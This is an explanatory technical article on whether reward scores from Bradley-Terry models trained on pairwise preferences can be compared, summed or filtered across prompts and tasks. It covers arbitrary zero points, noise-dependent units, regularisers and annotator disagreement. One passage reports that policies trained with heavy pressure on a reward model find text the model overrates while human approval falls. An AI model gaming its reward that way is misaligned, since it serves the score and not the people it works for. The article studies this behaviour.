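# Whether reward models trained from pairwise preferences can be combined across tasks and contexts

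## How comparisons become reward scores, and three ways of combining them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Language model developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that use human judgements in place of a hand-written goal. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Engineers then rank the scores in a single list, average them across tasks, or add the scores of several models. Whether the results mean anything depends on which properties of the scores the comparisons determine.

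### From choices to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early and influential example, in which annotators read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to a much wider range of requests, from brainstorming to question answering. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. People find comparing responses easier than scoring them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two answers is safer or more accurate. The choices are still noisy, as the 2022 contractors agreed with one another about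 73% of the time.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its older form, in which each item has a hidden positive strength and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward modelling uses:

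P(y chosen over y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and y and y' are the two responses. Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%.

Take two invented prompts. The medical prompt asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The coding prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Suppose a reward model gives the responses these scores:

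| | Medical response | Score | Coding response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | "Yes", with no caveat | 0 | Returns the middle element of the unsorted list | 2 |
| Middling | Warns that the two can clash and refers the user to a pharmacist | 1 | Sorts first, but fails on lists of even length | 4 |
| Good | Names the kinds of tablet that clash, explains the risk and suggests an alternative | 3 | Sorts, and handles even lengths and empty lists | 5 |

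On the medical prompt, the scores predict that the middling response beats the poor one 73% of the time and that the good response beats the middling one 88% of the time. On the coding prompt, the figures are 88% and 73%. The formula also gives the good coding response (5) an 88% chance of beating the good medical response (3), but no annotator compared the two, so the data can't be used to check that figure. Comparisons are confined to a single prompt because of how developers collect them. Bradley-Terry models of sport routinely use random pairings of players, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason for the single-prompt restriction.

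Training finds the scores by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If an annotator chose the response y_w over the response y_l, the loss on that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the dataset. A network that already puts the chosen response one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31; one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. Now suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them picks the first response. The average loss is lowest where σ of the score difference equals p, which happens when the difference is log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of the choice. The fitted gap therefore records how lopsided the vote was. Real datasets rarely hold many votes on one pair, so the network has to infer the odds from comparisons of similar responses.

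All this rests on strong simplifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and do not depend on the individual annotator. It also notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. The loss has nevertheless become the default for pairwise data, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

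### Training a policy against the scores

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the language model, which in this setting is called the policy. The policy is written π(y|x) because it assigns a probability to each response y given a prompt x. The training algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

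A policy that chases the score alone soon finds text that the reward model overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes a test of this, in which the researchers trained a range of policies with more and more pressure on the score and asked people to judge the summaries. Light pressure improved them. Under heavier pressure human approval fell away from the model's predictions, and in the end the two ran in opposite directions. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting model π0. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

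E_x [ E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x)) ]

The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over the policy's own responses. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under π0. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point even when moving away would increase reward. Because β is measured in points of reward per unit of divergence, any change in what a point of reward stands for also changes how strict the penalty is.

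### Zero point and unit

A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer agree about which of two days was warmer but show different numbers, because they differ in their zero point (0 °C is 32 °F) and in their unit (one Celsius degree spans 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees). Anyone who knows both facts can convert. Without them, a reading of 50 in one room and 30 in another settles nothing, since 50 °F is only 10 °C. Reward scores have the same two loose ends, and they have them separately in each context, whether the context is a single prompt, a task or a whole distribution of data. For a single prompt x one can write

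r'(x, y) = a(x) · r(x, y) + b(x), with a(x) greater than 0

where b(x) moves the zero point and a(x) changes the unit. Within one prompt this is a positive affine transformation: multiply by a positive number, then add a constant.

The zero point is arbitrary because b(x) cancels out of the loss, which contains only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Developers have long known this. In the 2020 summarisation work, they shifted the finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and in the 2022 work they did the same with human demonstrations. But a shift of this kind adds the same number to every score, so it doesn't change any offset between the medical and coding scores.

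The unit of reward is set by convention: a one-point lead always predicts 73% because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the noise in comparisons at 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from a more general one, in which each comparison is subject to logistic noise of scale s, by setting s to 1. In the general model, the probability of preferring y to y' is σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y')) / s), so doubling both s and every score changes no prediction. A point of reward is therefore an amount of choice noise, the variability that makes the same comparison come out differently on different occasions or with different annotators. Annotators may not be equally noisy about drug advice and about Python.

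How much of this matters depends on whether we need ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information gives only an order, such as good above middling above poor. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of differences. In the medical example, the step from middling to good is twice the step from poor to middling. That ratio stays the same under any positive affine transformation, but not under every transformation that preserves the order. A single choice by one annotator gives only ordinal information, while fitting the Bradley-Terry model to choice frequencies gives cardinal scores within one prompt. Comparing a step on the medical prompt with a step on the coding prompt also requires a shared scale, on which differences, and for some uses levels too, mean the same in every context.

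### Three operations that pass for combining

**Engineers compare one model's scores across prompts** when they filter a dataset. Lambert gives an example from rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many responses, keeps some high scorers and fine-tunes the language model on them. The example has five prompts with four responses each, and the developer keeps five responses in all. One rule is to keep the best response to each prompt. Another is to keep the five highest-scoring responses overall, which include two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, because the best response to the fifth scores 0.6 and the lowest score kept is 0.7. Selecting by overall score means treating a 0.7 on one prompt as better than a 0.6 on another, whereas selecting per prompt requires only the order within each prompt.

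Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves their ranking unchanged but can change which responses pass the filter. Suppose a filter keeps the top three of the six responses in the table: the good coding response, the middling coding response and the good medical response. Adding 4 to every medical score doesn't change any predicted choice between two responses to the same prompt, but the filter now keeps the good and middling medical responses and only one coding response.

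For this use, a given score, such as 4, must stand for the same quality on either prompt, which requires a common zero point and a common unit. It also requires first deciding what it means for medical advice to be as good as code. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use an outside criterion for this, such as human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They also observe that benchmarks such as RewardBench test only whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly, so a high score there is weak evidence that the model can filter.

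**Using separately trained models for different tasks in one training run.** A developer might train one reward model on medical comparisons and another on coding comparisons, then use both to train a single policy, with each model scoring responses to prompts from its own task. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose recipe Lambert describes, used a broadly similar mixture. Automatic checks rewarded correct solutions to reasoning problems, while preference reward models scored responses to general requests.

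In such a run, only one model scores each response, and nobody ranks drug advice against a program. The models' scores still need a shared scale, because the objective averages them over prompts and applies the same β throughout. If the coding model's scores were three times as large, the KL penalty would weigh only a third as much against them, and the policy would have reason to move further from π0 on coding prompts even though no annotator's opinion of code had changed. The shared scale must make differences comparable, so that a one-point improvement on a medical prompt is worth as much as one on a coding prompt. The zero points don't affect which policy is optimal, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt favours none of them.

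Some recent recipes avoid much of the problem. Developers train specialist models for individual domains, then distil them into one model. By Lambert's count, Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Each specialist can learn from its own domain's rewards, so developers don't have to combine medical and coding scores in one objective.

**Adding several models' scores for the same response.** In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained one Bradley-Terry model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons, and aligned a policy to both. Their baseline was the usual approach of adding the two scores, with or without weights. They object that strength in one property can then make up for weakness in the other. In their example, one response beats a reference response 90% of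 the time on each property, while another wins 99% of the time on one property and 45% on the other. The log odds add up to about 4.4 for each response, so the sum rates them equally, although someone who wants answers that are both helpful and harmless would prefer the first.

On the medical prompt, which response wins can depend on the units of the scores. Suppose the helpfulness model puts the good response two points above the middling one, while the harmlessness model, trained on the choices of annotators who disliked specific drug advice, puts it one point below. With equal weights, the good response wins by one point. If the harmlessness scores are multiplied by three, it loses by one point, although each model still ranks the responses as before. A shared scale for adding scores therefore has to set the rate at which points of helpfulness make up for points of harmlessness, and that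 rate has to hold on every prompt. No number of comparisons that each concern a single property can reveal it. The models' zero points don't affect the ranking in a plain sum, because together they add the same constant to the score of every response to the prompt.

Adding rewards together sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone has chosen it. *Decomposer* (2026), which turns symbolic music into programs, uses a reward with several weighted components and explains that those with high variance can dominate the total, even where the designer meant the others to count. It adopts a remedy from *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each reward separately within a group of responses to the same prompt before adding them up. This gives the components a similar spread among the sampled responses, but it does not show that a typical difference in one property matters as much as a typical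 difference in another.

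## Why each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point

The constant b(x) drops out of the loss, and also out of everything else that developers compute from comparisons within a prompt. To see why, let r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x), where b can be any function of the prompt. For two responses y and y' to the same prompt,

r'(x, y) − r'(x, y') = [r(x, y) + b(x)] − [r(x, y') + b(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y')

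The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss depend only on this score difference, so both are the same for r and r' on training and held-out data. Pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher, depends only on the sign of the difference. The ranking of responses to a prompt and the choice of the best of n responses also depend only on this sign.

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt is the only change that leaves every prediction the same. If r and r' give the same probability for every pair of responses to x, they also give the same reward differences, because σ is strictly increasing. So for any fixed response y0, r'(x, y) − r(x, y) equals r'(x, y0) − r(x, y0) for every y. The right-hand side doesn't involve y, so the two functions differ by a constant b(x). Even an unlimited number of annotators voting on every pair therefore couldn't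 determine b(x) for any prompt.

The arbitrary zero point comes from training on comparisons, so not every reward model has one. If people rate each response on a fixed scale and the network learns to predict the ratings h(x, y), the usual loss is (r(x, y) − h(x, y))², and adding b(x) to the scores changes the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that this loss pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average rating.

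### Two sets of scores for the same votes

Return to the medical and coding prompts. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer the good medical response to the middling one. For the coding prompt, take two new responses, both correct, one with explanatory comments and one without, and suppose 62% prefer the version with comments. The log odds give a gap of 2.0 on the medical prompt and 0.5 on the coding prompt. Here are two sets of scores with those gaps:

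| Response | Share of votes | Scores A | Scores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, good | 88% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Medical, middling | 12% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coding, with comments | 62% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Coding, without comments | 38% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With equal numbers of votes on the two prompts, both sets of scores have an average loss of about 0.52, the lowest possible. But scores A rank the good medical response first, then the two programs, then the middling medical response, while scores B rank both programs above both medical responses. A filter that keeps the two highest-scoring responses therefore keeps one medical response and one program under A, but both programs under B.

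Six overall rankings of the four responses are consistent with both majorities, and shifting both coding scores by the same amount can produce five of them. The votes rule out the sixth, which places both medical responses between the two programs, because it would require the coding gap to be larger than the medical gap. Even this conclusion assumes that a point of reward means the same on both prompts.

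### The comparison graph

The general result is easiest to see by drawing the data as a graph. Each response to a particular prompt is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if somebody compared those responses. A connected component consists of a node and every other node that can be reached from it along edges.

Within a component, the choice probabilities determine every difference in score, including differences between responses that nobody compared directly. If annotators compared the poor medical response with the middling one, and the middling with the good, the gaps of 1 and 2 add up to a gap of 3 between poor and good. No chain of comparisons connects responses in different components, so the gap between them can't be calculated this way. Raising every score in one component by the same amount doesn't change the difference between any two responses that were compared, so the scores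 are fixed only up to one constant per component. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, emphasise that if the study design rules out comparisons between two groups, their relative order stays unknown however many comparisons there are within each group.

When the whole graph is connected, the one free constant is harmless, and statisticians remove it by convention, for example by requiring the scores to sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers rules that require a weighted sum of the scores to equal zero, where the weights don't add up to zero. Switching between these rules shifts every score by the same amount. When the graph has several components, each needs its own rule, and switching the rule for one component shifts its scores relative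 to the others, as happened between scores A and B.

Ordinary preference data compare responses only within a prompt, so no component can span two prompts. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore has at least 10,000 components and leaves at least 9,999 relative offsets undetermined. The contractors in the 2022 work ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced one component per prompt, but a prompt can have more. If annotators see four responses as two separate pairs, that prompt has two components. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes the typical case as N responses with N/2 comparisons, where each response is compared once and the graph consists of isolated pairs. A single comparison between a medical response and a program would join their components, and some newer kinds of feedback include such comparisons.

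Chatbot leaderboards use the same formula but don't have a separate zero point for each prompt. Each node in their comparison graph is a chatbot, and the same chatbots are compared on medical prompts, coding prompts and everything else. In the leaderboard data that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A graph that dense is connected, so the scores share one arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. The leaderboard gets this connected graph by giving each chatbot a single score for all prompts, even if it is better at some than others. That score can't be used to judge whether a particular piece of medical advice is better than a particular program.

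### When the best-fitting scores are infinite

A connected graph doesn't guarantee usable estimates from a finite number of votes. If one response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always makes the recorded choices more probable, so its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The same happens if a group of responses never loses to anything outside the group.

In the late 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the condition that excludes such cases. His paper, which was about chess tournaments, used the Bradley-Terry formula more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry did. Lester Ford rediscovered the condition in 1957 and gave it a simple form. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, it must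 be possible to get from any item to any other by following arrows. The best-fitting scores are finite and unique up to one constant if and only if this condition holds.

Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that Zermelo also dealt with tournaments that fail the test. He split the players into the largest possible groups that each pass it on their own, though a group may contain only one player. Where every player in one group dominates every player in another, the ratio of the weaker group's strengths to the stronger group's goes to zero. Zermelo recognised that some groups are incomparable because their members never played each other. Responses to different prompts are incomparable for the same reason.

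Even within a prompt, preference data for reward models usually wouldn't give a finite answer if every response had its own freely fitted score. When a pair gets only one vote, the winner has never lost, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. It is 0.13 at a gap of two points, 0.018 at four and 0.00005 at ten.

Statisticians have fixes for this that also place unconnected groups on one scale. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a proposal by Conner and Grant to add a small fraction of a win in each direction to every pair of items, including pairs that were never compared, which guarantees a unique solution. Glickman notes another option, which is to start from a prior probability distribution over the scores and update it with the results. This works even if some groups of players never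 played each other. Both methods give a definite comparison between the medical responses and the programs, but that comparison comes from the artificial wins or the prior. In the four-response example, the artificial wins act as draws between medical advice and code, so they shift the two pairs until their midpoints coincide.

### What fills the gap in a trained network

A reward model computes scores from the text, using one set of weights for every prompt, instead of storing them, so it avoids the problem of one free score per response. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as a single function with shared parameters that replaces a separate Bradley-Terry model, with its own parameters, for each prompt.

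A toy version shows what sharing can and can't supply. Suppose the score is

r(x, y) = w₁ · (correctness of the response) + w₂ · (1 if the prompt is about code, 0 if not)

When annotators compare two programs, the second term is the same for both and cancels. The comparisons therefore determine w₁ but not w₂, and training leaves w₂ at its starting value. The difference in reward between a program and a piece of medical advice then has two parts: the difference in correctness, weighted by w₁, and w₂, which was set arbitrarily at initialisation. The first part extrapolates from comparisons within prompts, and its accuracy depends on the assumption that correctness counts equally on both prompts.

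Large reward models have a similar structure in their last step. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of them, W · h(x, y). On one comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

−σ(−Δr) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))

where Δr is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Any part of the hidden state that the two responses share cancels here, just as the coding term did. Developers usually set W at random before training, with a length of about one. Hong and colleagues trained four language models with four random seeds each and found that the length stayed close to one throughout.

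Unlike w₂ in the toy model, the zero points of a real network change during training, because training also changes the layers that produce h. The loss pushes the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses by equal amounts in opposite directions, but only by changing weights shared by all prompts. As a result, the average score for a prompt can drift, even though the drift does not reduce the loss. The zero points of the finished model therefore depend on what the language model learned before reward training, the random starting weights, the training data and any extra terms in the loss.

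The zero points may well differ between two models trained on the same comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds used in pretraining and in reward training. For summarisation and helpfulness, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across the 25. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. Zero points can't affect that choice, because they shift the scores of all 16 responses equally. So the seed changed even the order of responses within a prompt, which the loss trains. The loss doesn't train the offsets between prompts, so there is even less reason to expect those to agree.

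*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* treats the reward as a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together. It proves that, with enough comparisons, a neural network recovers the true reward up to a single additive constant shared by all prompts. But if people only compare responses to the same prompt, and the embedding reveals the prompt, adding any smooth function of the prompt to the true reward gives another smooth reward that predicts the same choices. Recovering the reward up to one constant then requires comparisons between prompts or a restriction on the network that rules out such functions.

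### Regularisers that pull scores towards zero

Developers can also choose the zero point deliberately. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to do so because they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or another cautious summary of their scores for a response. The median and the minimum are meaningless if each model's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Suppose one model gives the good medical response 3 and the middling one 1, while another gives the good response 10 and the middling one 11. Taking the lower score for each response leaves 3 and 1, so the good response wins. Subtracting 21 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores become −11 and −10, and the middling response wins.

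Their remedy was to add a penalty to the loss on each comparison:

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², with η small and positive

For an isolated pair, the penalty fixes b(x) without affecting the gap, because it is zero whenever the two scores lie equally far above and below zero, however large the gap is. In the example, it gives the medical responses scores of 1 and −1 and the programs scores of 0.25 and −0.25. When annotators compare every pair among three or more responses to a prompt, the two scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero, so the penalty also shrinks the gaps slightly.

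The penalty in effect assumes that the pairs people happened to compare are equally good on average for every prompt. If both programs are excellent and both medical answers are mediocre, the two pairs still have the same midpoint. A response's score also depends on its rival, because the score is half the response's lead. A response that beats a terrible rival 95% of the time gets about 1.5, while a superb response that beats another superb response 52% of the time gets 0.04. Shared weights soften this effect in a real network, since the same response can't have two scores, but the penalty still pushes scores in that direction. This does little harm for Eisenstein and colleagues' purpose, because their models only need to share a convention for each prompt, whether or not it makes prompts comparable with one another.

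The assumption is more reasonable for some data than for others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the same penalty to a reward model for mathematical reasoning. If every training pair sets a correct derivation against a flawed one, zero naturally marks the border between them, and it can do so on every problem. According to the paper, the penalty separates good responses from bad ones more clearly. For general requests, a pair may contain two good answers or two bad ones, so the midpoint does not reliably separate good from bad.

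Use of the penalty varies. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used library for training language models, lists the penalty as optional and off by default, and shows it with a weight of 0.01. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle both images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1, found that performance fell as the weight rose, and left the penalty out.

Hong and colleagues use a weaker constraint called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. It penalises the square of the average score over a whole training batch, so a prompt with high scores can offset a prompt with low ones. If the batch consists of the four responses in the table, subtracting 2.125 from all of scores A, or 3.125 from all of scores B, brings the penalty to zero, and the two sets still rank the responses differently. Over many random batches, the penalty does exert some pull on individual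 prompts. With one pair per prompt, its expected value is μ² + V/n, where μ is the mean of the prompts' midpoints, V is their variance and n is the number of prompts in a batch. The expected pairwise penalty is 4(μ² + V). So, relative to its pull on the overall average, the batch penalty pulls n times less strongly on differences between prompts than the pairwise penalty does.

Hong and colleagues designed this method to stop reward models from overfitting, not to make scores comparable across prompts. They trace the overfitting to hidden states whose lengths become too spread out as the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Penalising extreme scores limits this. They report gains of more than 5% on difficult preference-prediction tasks, and a policy trained against one of their regularised models wrote responses 40% shorter while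 its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose by 7%. These results are good reasons to use the method, but they are not evidence that a score of zero means the same quality on every prompt.

### Undetermined does not mean uninformative

The invariance proof shows that the loss on comparisons is the same for every b(x), but this doesn't mean that a trained model's zero points are noise. The trained network still has a particular b(x), which comes partly from weights that also learned to tell good responses from bad ones. If the network has learned that factual errors lower the score, a prompt whose responses all contain errors may well have a low average, and rightly so. The average may equally reflect the prompt's topic or length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements suggest that the zero points of current models carry some information about quality.

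Pairwise accuracy can't be used to measure how much a reward model's zero point varies between prompts. To measure that, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as ratings of responses to different prompts. This is also true for a model trained with a zero-centring penalty, because the penalty makes the zero point definite but can still leave it wrong for comparing medical advice with code.

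## How choice noise sets the unit of the scores

In the four-response example, 88% of annotators preferred the good medical response and 62% preferred the program with comments, which gave fitted gaps of 2.0 and 0.5. The two improvements could be worth exactly the same, even though one gap is four times the other, if the people judging medical advice were more careful than the people judging code.

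A random-utility model, a standard tool for analysing choices in economics, shows why. Suppose each response has a true value u(y), and an annotator who reads it perceives u(y) + ε, where ε is a fresh random error. The annotator picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve exactly, and

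P(y chosen over y') = σ(λ · (u(y) − u(y')))

The scale parameter λ is 1/s, where s is the noise scale from the general form of the Bradley-Terry model. Careful annotators make small errors and have a large λ. Even unlimited votes can't separate λ from the values, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns only their product, plus the usual arbitrary constant:

r(x, y) = λ(x) · u(x, y) + b(x)

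So λ(x) is the factor a(x) that stretches or shrinks score differences in a context. Here are values that fit the votes in the example:

| | True gap | λ | Share of votes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical pair, careful annotators | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Coding pair, hurried annotators | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |

The fitted gaps differ fourfold although the improvements are equally valuable. Other values of λ and the true gaps would fit the votes just as well. If λ were 4 for the medical pair and 0.25 for the coding pair, the true gaps would be 0.5 and 2, and the coding improvement would be four times as valuable as the medical one. Both medical responses could then lie between the two programs in value, so the votes would no longer exclude any overall ranking of the four responses.

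### The equal-noise assumption

Anyone who compares fitted gaps between contexts assumes that all of them have the same λ and the same link function, the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of choice. The link is logistic if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution and cumulative normal if they follow a normal distribution. The choice between these curves makes little difference for moderate majorities. An 88% majority implies a gap 4.1 times as large as a 62% majority does under the logistic curve, and 3.8 times as large under the normal one. For a 99.9% majority, the ratios to the 62% gap are 14 and 10.

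Sharing one network across tasks doesn't make the assumption true. Suppose a simple reward model has to give both improvements the same gap. Its loss is lowest with a gap of 1.1, which predicts a 75% majority on each prompt. Neither vote actually splits that way, but if the true gaps are equal, the model still gets the relative value of the two improvements right. A larger network can tell medical prompts from coding prompts, and by fitting gaps of 2.0 and 0.5 it lowers its average loss from 0.56 to 0.52, so training favors building the difference in noise into the scores.

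### Consistent annotators leave only an order

As annotators become more consistent, λ grows and the choice probabilities approach 0 or 1. In the limit, a true gap of 0.01 and a true gap of 100 produce the same unanimous votes, so the data contain only the order of the responses, not the size of the gap between them. The best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is for any response that never loses.

Developers can stop the gap between scores from growing by penalizing large scores, but then the penalty determines the size of the gap. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds c/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss so that the loss always has a minimum. For a single pair with a unanimous vote, the fitted gap is 3.9 when c is 0.01 and 5.8 when c is 0.001, whatever the choice was about.

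Cardinal information therefore depends on annotators making some mistakes, and cleaning the data can destroy it. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest that when several people label a pair, developers should replace their votes with the majority's choice. They show that reward modelling then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it defeats in a majority vote. This guarantees that a response preferred by a majority to every alternative comes first, which helps when choosing among responses to one prompt. But it discards information needed to compare gaps, since majorities of 88% and 62% both become 100%.

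A typical pair in preference data has only one label, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. When a reward model infers the odds of each choice from similar pairs, the noise it fits includes everything it can't predict. Suppose annotators always prefer the program without a bug. A reward model that can't detect the bug learns a score gap near zero, while one that can detect it learns a large gap from the same labels. The unit of the scores therefore depends on the reward model's abilities as well as on how careful the annotators are.

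### How economists compare noise between datasets

Economists who study discrete choices, such as whether to travel by train, bus or car, met the same problem when they wanted to merge datasets. Records of actual trips can't cover services that don't exist yet, and cost and travel time often rise together in these records, which makes their effects hard to separate. A survey about hypothetical trips can vary the two independently, but people's answers may be more erratic than their actual choices. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed fitting both kinds of data jointly, while allowing for bias and random error in the survey answers.

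Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, apply the method to a route served by rail, bus and car. They treat the value of a trip as a sum of attributes such as time and cost, with weights w, plus Gumbel noise. Fitting the actual trips gives λ₁w, and fitting the survey answers gives λ₂w. Neither dataset alone is enough to separate its λ from w. But if travellers trade time against money in the same way in both, w is the same, and dividing the survey's fitted weights by those from the trips gives λ₂/λ₁. With 255 actual choices and 434 survey choices, they estimated this ratio at 1.33. That would make the survey answers slightly less noisy than the trips, although the estimate did not differ significantly from 1.

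Morikawa and colleagues required only the trade-offs to match across the two datasets. They gave each dataset its own constants for how much people favour rail or bus beyond the measured attributes, because those constants differed significantly.

It is unclear whether they did match. λ cancels in the ratio of two weights from the same dataset, so these ratios can be compared directly across datasets. For business travellers, the actual trips imply that an hour on the main leg of the journey is worth about 1,500 yen, while the survey answers imply about 400, though both figures rest on imprecise estimates. *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) provides a formal test. The analyst first checks whether a model with common weights and a free relative scale fits about as well as separate models, and tests whether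 the scales are equal only if it does.

The first check, applied to the log-likelihoods that Morikawa and colleagues report, gives a statistic of 14.3 for three restrictions, above the 1% cut-off of 11.3. The check is rough because some travellers answered several survey questions, so their answers aren't independent. Still, it casts doubt on the common trade-offs, which the estimate of 1.33 relies on.

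To find out how noisy medical comparisons are relative to coding comparisons, a reward model developer needs at least one difference in value whose ratio between the two tasks is known. Suppose cutting the same amount of padding is equally valuable in medical advice and in explanations of code. If annotators prefer the shorter version 73% of the time on medical prompts and 62% on coding prompts, the fitted gaps are 1.0 and 0.5, so λ is twice as large for the medical comparisons. Halving all the medical gaps would then put the two tasks in the same unit. But if readers dislike padding twice as much in medical advice, λ is the same on both tasks. The gaps are then already in the same unit, and halving the medical ones would put them in different units.

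Even when every fitted weight differs by the same factor, noise is only one possible explanation. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a debate in consumer research, where some researchers argue that many apparent differences in taste are differences in randomness. On this view, people who choose more erratically have smaller weights on everything. The paper compares models with and without this effect on ten datasets. But doubling how much a person cares about everything has the same effect on their choices as halving the size of their errors, so attributing the difference to noise means assuming that the values are equal.

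### Disagreement between people

The random-utility model above describes one annotator, or several interchangeable ones, who would sometimes choose differently if asked again. An 88% majority can also arise because 88% of people always prefer one response and 12% always prefer the other. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues interpret the votes as the share of annotators who hold each preference. Once developers discard the annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same shares.

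Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator followed. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of the company's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

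Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who are poor and −1 point to each of the other 80%. On average it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the votes go against it, and the fitted gap is 1.4 in favour of leaving it out. If the information were worth 1,000 points to each of the poor students, every vote and the fitted gap would stay the same.

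More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response is preferred to the alternatives. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than an average of values does. They note that this can be a fault, as with the grant, or a safeguard against a small group with extreme preferences. Except for some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if annotators' differences from each response's average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition requires equal noise within a single set of responses, and it guarantees only their order. Without some such condition, no method using only comparisons can always recover even the order of the average values.

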